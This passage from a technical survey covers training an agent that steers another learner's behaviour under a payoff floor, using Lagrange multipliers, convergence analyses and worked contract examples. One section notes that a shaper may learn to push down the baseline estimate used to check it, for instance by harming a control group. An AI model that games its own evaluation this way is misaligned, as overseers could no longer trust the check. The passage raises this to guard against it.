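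The result implies that even complete records of the learner's behaviour and payoffs under shaping can leave its baseline undetermined. Suppose $\pi_0$ always plays up, so that the learner's baseline is 0.1 in game 1 and 1 in game 2. If the shaper instead always plays down and the learner always plays right, the learner earns 1 per round in both games and the records are identical.

Despite the theorem, an experimenter can measure the baseline by running a twin or a control learner against a partner that always plays up and recording what it earns. This doesn't require working out the payoff table or predicting best replies, and it doesn't reduce the shaper's payoff because it takes place outside the shaper's own game. The theorem also describes a worst case, since the learner in the proof uses an algorithm designed with that particular shaper in mind.

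A shaper that knows more about the learner's update rule can succeed. Zhang and colleagues give methods for two cases. In one, the learner has two actions and each update improves its payoff against the shaper's last move. In the other, it follows a known gradient-type rule with known step sizes. What the shaper recovers in the second case is the payoff table up to a positive scale factor $c$ and an offset $\mu(a)$ that depends only on the shaper's action:

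$$u_L(a,b)=c\,u'_L(a,b)+\mu(a)$$

Payoff tables related in this way have the same best replies, so the difference is irrelevant to steering. For a payoff floor it can be decisive. Take the prisoner's dilemma used so far, and subtract 3 from both of the learner's payoffs whenever the shaper cooperates:

| | Original payoffs | With the offset |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Shaper cooperates, learner defects | 4 | 1 |
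| Shaper defects, learner cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |

Defecting still gains the learner one point whatever the shaper does, so a learner that responds only to such differences will behave identically with either table, and no amount of data on how it plays would distinguish the two. Suppose a shaper moves the learner from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The learner ends 2 points above its baseline with the original payoffs, but 1 point below it with the offset.

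Paying the learner and watching its response can determine the scale, because a known payment gives a unit of measurement. This does not reveal the offset, because an amount that doesn't depend on the learner's own action doesn't affect its choices. Letting the learner choose between partners would reveal something about the offset, because that choice determines which offset the learner receives.

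The simplest solution is to measure payoffs directly. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) does this for very large populations. Its mediator doesn't know the agents' rewards in advance, but after each round it observes the population's overall behaviour, the path of one randomly chosen agent, and noisy readings of that agent's rewards. A program's reward signal is usually easy to log, but a person's rewards may not be. Clicks and hours of use record only behaviour, which doesn't determine the offset.

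### Allowing for error in the baseline

Whatever the method, the estimate $\hat B$ will differ somewhat from the true baseline. If it is too low by $\delta$, a shaper that meets the estimated floor satisfies only

$$U_L(\pi_S)\ \ge\ \hat B-\varepsilon\ =\ U_L(\pi_0)-\delta-\varepsilon$$

If the estimate of what the learner would have earned without influence is too low, the guarantee permits an extra shortfall equal to the error. A shaper that gains from the learner's losses will tend to cause the largest shortfall permitted. An overestimate doesn't harm the learner, though it may rule out some harmless shaping.

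Because the two errors have such different consequences, the floor should use an upper confidence bound instead of the best estimate. For $n$ independent runs whose payoffs have standard deviation $s$, an approximate 95 per cent bound is

$$B^{+}=\hat B+1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

With 100 runs, an average of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the upper bound is 1.08. The shaped learner's payoff is also an estimate, and the cautious choice for it is a lower bound. Daoudi and colleagues combine the two bounds in the same way when the value of their agent's baseline is unknown, comparing a low estimate of the agent's performance with a high estimate of the baseline's.

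Twins allow a single bound on the difference, and shared seeds make that bound tighter. With unit variances and 100 pairs, the margin is 0.23 if the seeds are independent and 0.10 if shared seeds give the twins' earnings a correlation of 0.8.

With a margin, even a shaper that follows $\pi_0$ exactly can fall short of $B^{+}$ and fail the check. Daoudi and colleagues' agent avoids this deadlock by returning to the baseline policy whenever a new policy fails. A payoff floor needs a similar rule that always permits following $\pi_0$.

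Confidence bounds cover only random error. In the recommender study, the standard errors were all below 0.1, yet the estimated score for the penalised recommender was 1.18 too low, more than any ordinary margin would have covered. Confidence bounds also miss the bias that comes from capping weights or from a control group that interacts with shaped learners. If the experimenter can use two methods with different weaknesses, such as a fitted model and a small isolated control group, a large disagreement between them is a warning that at least one may be biased, and the higher estimate is safer to use.

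Finally, the party that trains the shaper should not also estimate the baseline. It gains from a low estimate and makes many small decisions that could affect the result, such as which learners to copy, which runs to discard and which model to prefer. The shaper can also lower the estimate without its developer intending it. If someone keeps refitting the learner model on data from the shaper's own runs, training may favour behaviour that lowers the estimate. A shaper whose learners mix with the control group can also benefit from reducing that group's earnings.

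An estimator independent of the developer should therefore choose the learners, run the twins or the control group on its own machines, and give the developer a fixed number before training starts. It should also be independent of the learner's owner, who gains from a high estimate.

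## Training the shaper with a Lagrange multiplier

Once a developer has a number for the no-influence baseline, the floor can become part of the shaper's training. Let $U_S(\theta)$ and $U_L(\theta)$ be the average payoffs per round of the shaper and the learner when the shaper uses parameters $\theta$. Both averages cover a whole trial, from the learner's first episode to its last, and all the learners that the developer trains against. Let $b$ be the estimated baseline less the tolerance. The training problem is

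$$\max_{\theta}\ U_S(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad U_L(\theta)\ \ge\ b$$

The Lagrangian moves the constraint into the objective:

$$\mathcal L(\theta,\lambda)=U_S(\theta)+\lambda\big(U_L(\theta)-b\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0$$

Training maximizes $\mathcal L$ over the shaper's parameters and minimizes it over the multiplier $\lambda$. If the shaper breaks the floor, the bracket is negative, and increasing $\lambda$ lowers $\mathcal L$ without limit. If the shaper meets the floor, the minimum of $\mathcal L$ over $\lambda$ is $U_S$. The shaper's best choice against the worst multiplier is therefore the policy with the highest $U_S$ among those that meet the floor.

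For a fixed $\lambda$, the level $b$ does not depend on $\theta$, so the shaper only has to maximise $U_S+\lambda U_L$, which is ordinary shaping with a different reward. Researchers call a reinforcement learning problem with constraints of this kind a constrained Markov decision process. They usually study constraints on cost or danger, but the mathematics is the same when the constraint is on another party's payoff.

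### The algorithm line by line

The developer sets $\lambda=0$, picks step sizes $\eta_\theta$ and $\eta_\lambda$, and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw $n$ learners with fresh starting parameters.
2. Run a shaped trial with each. Record the average payoffs per round, $S_i$ for the shaper and $L_i$ for the learner.
3. Run a baseline trial with a twin of each learner, using the same random seeds and a partner that follows $\pi_0$. Record the twin's average payoff $B_i$.
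4. Score each shaped trial as $S_i+\lambda L_i$ and take a step of size $\eta_\theta$ that raises the average score.
5. Compute the measured shortfall beyond the tolerance, which is negative when there is slack:
$$d=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(B_i-L_i)-\varepsilon$$
6. Update the multiplier, never letting it go below zero:
$$\lambda\leftarrow\max(0,\ \lambda+\eta_\lambda d)$$

Step 3 does not have to run every time, because one set of twin runs can supply a fixed $b$. Step 5 then becomes $b$ minus the average of the $L_i$.

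Step 4 can use any training method that treats the trial as a black box. For DUOS, Lee and colleagues add random noise to the shaper's updates, run four trials from the same starting policies, and compare each trial's score with the average of the other three. This avoids differentiating through anyone's learning, and the comparison removes much of the variation in scores due to the starting policies. It also helps to estimate the two payoffs with separate value networks, as *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) does for rewards and safety costs, because a change in $\lambda$ then affects only how the two estimates combine.

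When the floor has plenty of slack, random error can push $\lambda$ above zero, but the lower limit in step 6 stops it from going below, so the shaper puts a small, unnecessary weight on the learner's payoff. This slightly lowers the shaper's payoff and does not harm the learner. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, update the logarithm of the multiplier instead, which keeps the multiplier positive without a cut-off but also prevents it from reaching zero.

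### Why a fixed weight is not enough

A simpler plan is to train the shaper on $U_S+wU_L$ with a fixed weight $w$. The variant of ShapeLLM that rewards the shaper with the sum of both payoffs is the case $w=1$. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper then gets 6 for cooperating and 4 for defecting if the learner cooperates, and 4 for cooperating and 2 for defecting if the learner defects, so it should cooperate whatever the learner does. The learner's payoffs have not changed, so it should still defect. Garcia Segura and colleagues noted this shift in the equilibrium and gave the shaper a different reward.

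At that equilibrium the learner gets 4 and the shaper gets 0, whereas two naive learners would get 1 each. The learner is 3 points above its floor, and the shaper would have done better not to shape. Mutual cooperation would be worth more to this shaper, but reaching it would require the shaper to make its cooperation depend on the learner's. With the sum reward, the shaper has no short-term reason to withhold cooperation.

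Smaller weights do not fix this. In a single round, the shaper prefers to cooperate when $w$ is above 1/3 and to defect when it is below. This threshold differs between games. In matching pennies the two payoffs always sum to zero, so the weighted sum equals $(1-w)U_S$, and the shaper tries to win everything when $w$ is below 1 and to lose everything when it is above 1. The right weight also depends on the units, so recording the learner's payoffs in pence instead of pounds divides it by a hundred.

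DUOS also uses fixed weights, though for a different purpose. When two copies of the agent train against each other, each one's reward is the average of their payoffs. When the agent trains against a naive learner, its reward is only its own payoff, so the learner's payoff has a weight of zero.

### The free-fall contract under a floor

The three-action contract of Guruganesh and colleagues is simple enough to solve by hand when a floor is added. In the original, the principal pays slightly more than 2/3 per success for half of the rounds and then nothing. Suppose instead that the higher rate lasts for a share $q$ of the $T$ rounds, with $q$ at least 1/2.

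The payoffs per round in the two phases are as before: 1/6 and then −1/6 for the learner, 1/3 and then 1/2 for the principal. The running total of action 2 is now $qT/6$ at the switch and $(2q-1)T/6$ at the end. This is not negative, so the learner still works to the last round. The averages over all rounds are

$$U_L=\frac q6-\frac{1-q}6=\frac{2q-1}{6},\qquad U_S=\frac q3+\frac{1-q}2=\frac12-\frac q6$$

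A floor $b$ between 0 and 1/6 requires $q\ge(1+6b)/2$. The principal's payoff falls as $q$ rises, so it chooses the smallest permitted value and earns

$$U_S=\frac12-\frac{1+6b}{12}=\frac5{12}-\frac b2$$

| Floor $b$ | Share of rounds at 2/3 | Learner | Principal | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 5/12 | 5/12 |
| 1/12 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 3/8 | 11/24 |
| 1/6 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Each unit of payoff guaranteed to the learner lowers the principal's payoff by only half a unit, because a longer paid phase also means more work on action 3, the most productive one. The Lagrange multiplier at the solution equals this rate of one half.

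No other sequence of share contracts does better for the principal under the same floor. A mean-based learner earns about what the best reply to the average contract would have earned, so a learner that earns $b$ on average has received an average contract of $2b+1/3$. Action 3 leads only while the running average of the contract is at least 2/3, and payments cannot be negative. Action 3 can therefore lead for at most a fraction $(2b+1/3)/(2/3)=(1+6b)/2$ of the rounds, which is how long it leads under the schedule above.

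### Why training oscillates

The difficulty lies in reaching this solution with a multiplier. Substituting the two payoffs into the Lagrangian gives

$$\mathcal L(q,\lambda)=\frac12-\frac{\lambda}{6}-\lambda b+\frac{2\lambda-1}{6}\,q$$

which is a straight line in $q$. If $\lambda$ is below 1/2, the line slopes down and the principal's best choice is $q=1/2$, which leaves the learner with 0. If $\lambda$ is above 1/2, the best choice is $q=1$, and the learner gets 1/6. At exactly 1/2 every $q$ is equally good, so even the correct multiplier does not tell the principal to choose $3/4$.

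In an example with $b=1/12$ and $\eta_\lambda=0.48$, the principal finds its best $q$ in each iteration. The multiplier starts at 0 and rises by 0.04 in each of the first 13 iterations, during which the learner gets nothing. When $\lambda$ reaches 0.52, the principal switches to $q=1$. The slack then brings $\lambda$ back to 0.48, and the principal switches back. The two contracts alternate from then on. A smaller step size would keep $\lambda$ closer to 1/2, but $q$ would still jump from one end of its range to the other.

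Small policy steps replace the jumps with a slow circling. If $q$ and $\lambda$ both take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time,

$$q\leftarrow q+\frac\eta3\Big(\lambda-\frac12\Big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\lambda-\frac\eta3\Big(q-\frac34\Big)$$

then each iteration multiplies their distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2/9}$. With $\eta=0.3$ the distance grows by half a per cent per iteration and doubles in about 140, until $q$ hits one of its limits. Belouadah and colleagues attribute such swings to lag: the multiplier is still small when a violation begins and still large after the violation has ended.

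Something does converge. Step 6 implies that $\lambda$ rises by at least $\eta_\lambda d_k$ in iteration $k$, so if $\lambda$ starts at zero, adding up $K$ iterations gives

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}d_k\ \le\ \frac{\lambda_K}{\eta_\lambda K}$$

where $\lambda_K$ is the multiplier after the last of them. As long as the multiplier stays bounded, the average shortfall over iterations shrinks to zero or below. The standard guarantees for methods of this type, which researchers call primal-dual, are of the same sort. They apply to a mixture policy, which stores the shaper from every iteration and picks one at random for each use.

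In the contract example, a long run of alternating contracts gives a mixture in which the principal averages 3/8 and the learner averages 1/12, the same as at the solution. But half of the learners get 0. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that practitioners rarely store all the policies and usually deploy the final one, which the guarantee does not cover. Here the final contract would give every learner 0 or every learner 1/6, depending on when training stopped.

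### Making the final policy converge

Researchers have therefore looked for last-iterate guarantees, which cover the final policy. Most of their methods add curvature to the Lagrangian so that a small change in the multiplier produces only a small change in the policy, or so that the multiplier converges.

**Regularising the multiplier.** Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, add a penalty of $\tfrac\omega2\lambda^2$ on large multipliers. For a payoff floor, step 6 becomes

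$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta_\lambda(d-\omega\lambda)\big)$$

The additional term damps the circling but leaves some shortfall, because the multiplier now settles where $d=\omega\lambda$ instead of $d=0$. In the contract example, $\lambda$ settles at 1/2 and the learner ends $\omega/2$ below the floor. With $\omega=0.02$, the shortfall is 0.01 and $q$ is 0.72 instead of 0.75. The developer can correct for this by aiming at a floor that is higher by $\omega\lambda$.

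Montenegro and colleagues' guarantee covers continuous states and actions, any number of constraints, and the deterministic policy that results from switching off exploration noise after training. It assumes gradient domination, which roughly means that a policy no small change can improve is already close to the best one. This assumption is doubtful for shaping, because a shaper that always defects may not benefit from any small increase in cooperation, even though tit-for-tat would give it a much higher return.

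**Regularising the policy.** A second approach rewards the shaper for randomness, measured by entropy, with a strength $\tau$. If the principal chooses only between $q=1/2$ and $q=1$, it then picks $q=1$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{2\lambda-1}{12\tau}\big)}$$

With $\tau=0.01$, multipliers of 0.48 and 0.52 give probabilities of 42 and 58 per cent, whereas the plain method jumps from 0 to 100. The multiplier can now converge, but the resulting policy still gives each learner 0 or 1/6 at random. The randomness has moved from the choice among stored shapers into a single shaper, and the floor still holds only on average over learners.

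*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses methods of this kind. In dual descent, the shaper solves its problem accurately before each change in the multiplier, which needs the fewest policy updates in theory but is cumbersome. If the shaper instead makes $K$ policy updates per change and starts from a good policy, the number of updates needed for an error of $\epsilon$ grows like $1/\epsilon^{2+3/2^K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent is 3.5 with one update per change and about 2.4 with three.

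**Penalising the shortfall directly.** The augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty on violations. With one constraint the shaper maximises, up to a constant,

$$U_S(\theta)-\frac\beta2\Big[b+\frac\lambda\beta-U_L(\theta)\Big]_+^2$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. In the gradient, the weight on the learner's payoff becomes $\lambda+\beta\,(b-U_L)$, with a minimum of zero. The first part remembers past shortfalls and the second responds to the present one. After each solution, Lu and colleagues raise $\lambda$ by $\beta/2$ times the remaining shortfall. In the contract example with $b=1/12$ and $\beta=12$, this produces:

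| Iteration | Multiplier | Share of rounds at 2/3 | Learner's payoff | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5/8 | 1/24 | 1/24 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 11/16 | 1/16 | 1/48 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 23/32 | 7/96 | 1/96 |
| Limit | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 0 |

The shortfall halves each time without oscillation, and the method converges to the single contract that gives every learner 1/12. A larger $\beta$ reduces the early shortfalls but makes each policy problem harder to solve numerically. On simulated robot-control tasks with neural networks, the method performed about as well as established, heavily tuned alternatives.

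CSPO uses a similar correction but makes it weaker where a small policy change moves the constrained quantity a lot, and stronger where the constraint is flat. The correction applies only during violations, and in the contract example it adds a weight of up to 9 times the shortfall. At $q=1/2$ the added weight is 0.75, which is enough to start moving the principal back toward the floor while $\lambda$ is still zero. Belouadah and colleagues proved that the correction leaves the problem's candidate solutions unchanged, but their convergence result guarantees only a point where the gradient is nearly zero, which may be far from the best policy.

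The proven rates for the other methods differ considerably. The table gives the number of policy-gradient evaluations needed to reach an error of $\epsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors. It includes an earlier method by Müller and colleagues that regularises both the policy and the multiplier.

| Method | Evaluations | Effect of halving the error | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual descent with regularised multiplier | $1/\epsilon^2$ | 4 times as many | Finite states and actions |
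| One policy update per multiplier update, good start | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ | 11 times | Finite, or simple linear features |
| One policy update per multiplier update, any start | $1/\epsilon^5$ | 32 times | Finite states and actions |
| Augmented Lagrangian | $1/\epsilon^6$ | 64 times | As in the second row, plus full coverage |
| Müller and colleagues | $1/\epsilon^{10}$ | 1,024 times | Episodes of fixed length |

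None of these rates applies directly to shaping. The state of a shaping problem includes the learner's parameters, which are continuous and hidden from the shaper. Full coverage would mean that a trial might begin with the learner's parameters at any values, including those reached after the shaper has exploited it for a hundred episodes, whereas real trials begin with fresh learners. The results are better evidence about which methods oscillate than about how long training a shaper would take.

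### Violations that cannot cancel

A last-iterate guarantee also doesn't cover earlier iterations of training. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) sets out several such criteria and warns against treating them as interchangeable. Which one matters here depends on who the learners in training are. If they are simulated, a shaper can push them below the floor many times before release without hurting anybody, but if they are users of a live service, any iteration can leave real people worse off.

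Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, separate two ways of adding up violations over $K$ iterations:

$$\text{weak}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}d_k,\qquad\text{strong}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}[d_k]_+$$

The weak sum lets a generous iteration offset a harsh one. The paper's example is a driverless car, which cannot make up for earlier crashes by driving with extra care later. Over 1,000 iterations of the alternating contracts, the weak sum is zero, and the strong sum is 500 times 1/12, or about 42.

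Their algorithm keeps the strong sum to the order of $\sqrt K$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier method of comparable efficiency, also by Müller and colleagues, achieved $K^{0.93}$. Halving the average violation per iteration takes 4 times as many iterations under the newer bound and about 20,000 times as many under the older one. The newer algorithm sets each multiplier to one large value if an optimistic estimate shows a violation and to zero otherwise, while the policy changes slowly.

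Aiming slightly above the floor is another way to prevent violations. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) trains against a stricter threshold so that the remaining error does not violate the real one. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) starts with a safety margin and shrinks it over time, which keeps the total strong violation nearly constant however long training lasts. In the contract example, a margin of 0.02 would cost the principal 0.01 per round.

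### When no policy clears the floor with room to spare

Nearly all of these guarantees assume strict feasibility, also known as Slater's condition: some policy must satisfy the constraint with a positive margin $m$. The margin limits how large the multiplier has to be. Let $\bar\theta$ be a policy that clears the floor by $m$, and let $U_S^*$ be the shaper's best payoff under the floor. If the Lagrangian problem has the same value as the constrained one, then no policy can push $\mathcal L$ above $U_S^*$ at the best multiplier $\lambda^*$, so

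$$U_S(\bar\theta)+\lambda^* m\ \le\ U_S^*\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \lambda^*\ \le\ \frac{U_S^*-U_S(\bar\theta)}{m}$$

The full-length contract with $b=1/12$ clears the floor by 1/12 and gives the principal 1/3. The bound is $(3/8-1/3)\div(1/12)=1/2$, which equals the exact multiplier.

A payoff floor does not guarantee such a margin. The only policy certain to meet the floor is $\pi_0$, which meets it exactly, so the only certain margin is the tolerance. If shaping under the floor would gain the shaper 0.5 per round and the tolerance is 0.05, the multiplier could be as large as 10. The algorithm of Stradi and colleagues is even more sensitive to the margin. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and episodes of 100 rounds, a margin of 0.01 per round makes its large value 101, so the shaper's own payoff hardly counts. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback* (2024)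 gives guarantees for a margin of any size.

In some games no larger margin exists. A learner that already hunts stag with a partner that does the same earns 4, the most it can earn. If the estimator adds an allowance for error and reports a baseline of 4.08, and the tolerance is 0.05, the floor is 4.03, which no shaper can reach. The measured shortfall is at least 0.03 in every iteration, so the multiplier rises throughout training. A multiplier that keeps rising after the learner's payoff has stopped improving is a sign of this problem.

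A ShapeLLM shaper keeps its parameters fixed throughout a trial, so it may be unable to imitate $\pi_0$ when $\pi_0$ is a naive learner that updates after every episode. The simplest fix is to add an action at the start of the trial that lets $\pi_0$ play in the shaper's place until the trial ends. Another is to let the shaper transfer a flat amount of its own payoff to the learner, which doesn't affect the learner's choices. The transfer also keeps $\lambda^*$ at 1 or below, since the shaper can always raise the learner's payoff by one unit by giving up one unit of its own.

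If the payoff floor changes during training, it needs a margin at every value it may take. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) shows this for constraints that depend on a second set of parameters. If those parameters can change the constrained payoff by up to $\delta$ in each step, a policy that clears the original threshold by $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ is enough, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, that is a margin of 1 in total discounted payoff. The floor would change in methods such as DUOS, which trains new opponents against the current shaper in each of six rounds and adds them to the training population. Each addition changes the average baseline, so a developer who wanted a floor would have to measure the baseline again.

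### How hard optimal shaping is

Dual descent and the augmented Lagrangian both require maximising $U_S+\lambda U_L$ well. When $\lambda=0$, this problem is optimal shaping without a floor, which no efficient method solves in general.

*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proves this for a learner that uses multiplicative weights. The shaper knows both payoff tables and the learner's exact rule, and only needs to find a good sequence of $T$ moves. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm whose running time is polynomial in $T$ can always get within $cT$ of the best total payoff, for some constant $c>0$. The loss per round therefore does not shrink to zero as the game gets longer. The proof encodes a version of the travelling salesman problem in which all distances are 1 or 2, so finding the best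 order of moves amounts to finding the best tour.

*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended the result to deterministic mean-based learners that react sharply enough to differences in running totals. The result holds even if the shaper can randomise in every round. In the paper's construction, the shaper first makes the learner receptive to a particular option and then profits from it. Some options are incompatible, and the learner has extra actions that reduce the shaper's profit if the shaper tries to prepare two incompatible options together. Choosing the best compatible set is a known hard problem.

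A floor on the learner's payoff does not make the general problem easier. A floor below the learner's worst possible payoff excludes no solutions, so any method that solves every constrained problem could also solve the unconstrained one.

The hardness results have important exceptions. In zero-sum games, a shaper that plays its best reply to the learner's current mixture falls short of the optimal payoff by at most the learner's regret. Guruganesh and colleagues' method computes the best free-fall contract efficiently. Assos and colleagues also cite an efficient algorithm for games in which each side has two actions, which covers every game in the ShapeLLM experiments. The hard cases have action sets that grow with $T$ and payoffs chosen to make the problem difficult, so they do not show that shaping is hard in typical games.

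The hardness result concerns how close the shaper gets to its own best payoff. A developer can still measure whether a finished shaper meets the floor, so settling for a mediocre shaper that passes lowers the shaper's profit without reducing the learner's protection. But because of the hardness result, failing to find a profitable shaper that meets the floor is only weak evidence that none exists.

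### The nearest existing methods

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published method that trains a shaper under this floor, with the learner's payoff over its whole learning period on one side and its payoff in a separate history without influence on the other. The closest is Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev's mediator. In each round, or once every few rounds, agents decide whether to let the mediator act for them. The mediator maximises the total payoff of those that agree, subject to the condition that an agent which joins should expect at least what it would get by staying out. If $V_i^{\text{in}}$ and $V_i^{\text{out}}$ are estimates of those two payoffs, its multiplier moves by

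$$\log\lambda_i\leftarrow\log\lambda_i-\alpha\,\big(V_i^{\text{in}}-V_i^{\text{out}}\big)$$

This is step 6 of the algorithm in logarithmic form, with a counterfactual payoff in place of the baseline. A second set of multipliers discourages free riding by ensuring that agents do not gain from staying outside the group.

The researchers tested the mediator in a public good game, where agents keep a unit of wealth or put it into a pot that grows and pays out equally to everyone. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rewards were:

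| Mediator | 3 agents | 10 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Maximises total payoff, no constraints | 0.652 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| With both sets of constraints | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.817 |

With three agents, the mediator should in theory contribute with probability 0.75 when only two have joined, so that the third gains nothing by staying out. The trained mediator contributed with probability 0.774. Adjusting the multipliers using an estimated counterfactual can therefore bring the mediator fairly close to the required balance while the other agents are still learning.

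The mediator differs from a floor-constrained shaper in three ways. Its agents can refuse to use it, so it loses them if it treats them badly. Its objective is their total payoff, which already favours them. Its counterfactual covers only an agent's decision to stay out from the present state onward, with the other agents as they now are, so it would miss any harm the mediator had already done to an agent's habits. Ivanov and colleagues note that the mediator can always satisfy the constraints by copying what the agents would have done anyway. It then has no effect and no slack in the constraints, like a shaper that follows $\pi_0$.

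*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) takes a different approach to a similar problem. Its mediator recommends actions to learners whose payoffs it does not know at first, and updates its estimates of those payoffs over time. It uses a Lagrangian to keep the recommendations worth following, and the paper's error bound includes the error in the payoff estimates. However, the constraint limits what a player could gain by disobeying, so a player who obeys in every round may still earn less than it would have without the mediator.

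A floor-constrained shaper would combine the trial-by-trial training loop that Garcia Segura and colleagues ran with language models and multiplier updates. Researchers have tested multiplier updates on robots and simulated markets of agents, but not on another party's learning. The free-fall calculation shows that the combination has a sensible solution in one small game. An obvious first experiment is to repeat the ShapeLLM runs in the prisoner's dilemma with a floor of 1 and an augmented Lagrangian, to see whether the learner's payoff rises from 0.10 to the floor or the shaper stops shaping.

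## Holding the floor throughout the learning process

The constraint $U_L(\theta)\ge b$ applies to the learner's payoff averaged over a whole trial, so a shaper can satisfy it by treating the learner badly at first and well later, or the other way round. If the bad treatment comes first and the relationship ends while the learner is still below its baseline, the learner never makes up the loss. If the bad treatment comes last, the learner would do better to leave once it has only losses ahead.

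### Total, running and onward floors

Let $w_s$ be the learner's baseline payoff in round $s$. Its accumulated margin after $t$ rounds is

$$X_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\big(u_L(a^s,b^s)-w_s\big)$$

With $h^t$ for the history up to date $t$, and leaving tolerances aside, a floor can take three forms:

| Floor | Condition |
|---|---|
| Total | $\mathbb{E}[X_T]\ge 0$ |
| Running | $\mathbb{E}[X_t]\ge 0$ at every date $t$ |
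| Onward | $\mathbb{E}[X_T-X_t\mid h^t]\ge 0$ at every date and after every history |

*Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021) defines the total and onward conditions for an outside option of 0, and calls them overall and dynamic individual rationality. The overall version suits an agent that can decline at the start but can't leave halfway. The dynamic version gives the agent no reason to leave at any point. The running floor is closer to the guarantee in *Sequential Mechanisms with ex-post Participation Guarantees* (Ashlagi, Daskalakis and Haghpanah, 2016) that, at the end of every period, no buyer is worse off for having taken part so far. Earlier work on repeated sales mostly required only that buyers expect to gain from the remaining periods.

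The running floor and the onward floor each imply the total floor, but neither implies the other. A learner with margins of 3, −1 and −1 is always ahead, so it meets the running floor, but it fails the onward floor because it loses 2 over the last two rounds. If the same margins come in reverse order, the learner is behind for the first two rounds and fails the running floor, but it meets the onward floor because the margins still to come always add up to at least 1.

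The free-fall contract separates the floors clearly. With an outside option of 0 and 1,200 rounds, the learner's position is roughly:

| Rounds played | Earned so far | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50 | −50 |
| 600 | 100 | −100 |
| 900 | 50 | −50 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0 |

Over $T$ rounds, the learner has gained $T/12$ by the halfway point and ends at 0, so the contract meets the total and running floors. The remaining payoff at the halfway point is $-T/12$, so the contract fails the onward floor. It fails this floor from the first round, because the learner will lose everything it gains.

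An onward floor of 0 would take away the principal's whole gain from changing the contract in this game. Suppose the learner takes action 3, the most productive one, in a share $q$ of the rounds. When it last does so, the average contract so far is at least 2/3, so the learner has earned at least $qT/6$. The onward floor means that it cannot expect to lose any of this later. Action 3 creates 1/2 per round for the two parties together and action 2 creates 1/3, so their joint payoff is at most

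$$\frac{qT}{2}+\frac{(1-q)T}{3}=\frac T3+\frac{qT}{6}$$

After the learner's share, at most $T/3$ is left for the principal, which it could have earned from a fixed contract.

An onward floor of 0 could sometimes leave the learner with less. Guruganesh and colleagues found games with many actions where a free-fall contract benefits both sides. The learner also works unpaid at the end under those contracts, so the floor would forbid them.

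Both stricter floors need a baseline for every date, since the unshaped learner's payoff changes as it learns. Two naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma that start by choosing at random each earn 2 per round at first, then drift toward 1. A flat baseline at their long-run average would be too lenient early on and too strict later. Twin runs already provide the payoff at every date. For an onward floor, the trainer also has to decide what "still to come" means. It could mean the rest of the twin's path, or it could mean what this learner, as it now is, would earn if the shaper withdrew, though the second option brings back the ratchet.

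### Bank-account mechanisms

Auction theorists have a device that secures the running floor whatever happens. In Mirrokni, Paes Leme and colleagues (2016), *Optimal dynamic mechanisms with ex-post IR via bank accounts*, a seller offers new items in each period to a buyer, who learns its value for them only when they arrive. The seller keeps an account in the buyer's name. The balance $\text{bal}_t$ starts at zero, and each period has three steps:

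1. The seller takes an amount $s_t$ out of the account as revenue. It can't take more than the balance.
2. The buyer reports its value, and the seller holds a sale in which honesty is the buyer's best policy. The terms may depend on the balance. The buyer gains $\hat u_t$ from the sale.
3. The seller credits the account with a deposit $d_t$, which can't exceed $\hat u_t$.

The balance then becomes

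$$\text{bal}_{t+1}=\text{bal}_t-s_t+d_t$$

The deposit is not a payment. It records how much of the buyer's gain the seller may take back later. The guarantee follows by adding up the periods:

$$\sum_{r=1}^{t}(\hat u_r-s_r)\ \ge\ \sum_{r=1}^{t}(d_r-s_r)=\text{bal}_{t+1}\ \ge\ 0$$

The left side is the buyer's actual payoff so far, so the running floor holds in every run and not only on average.

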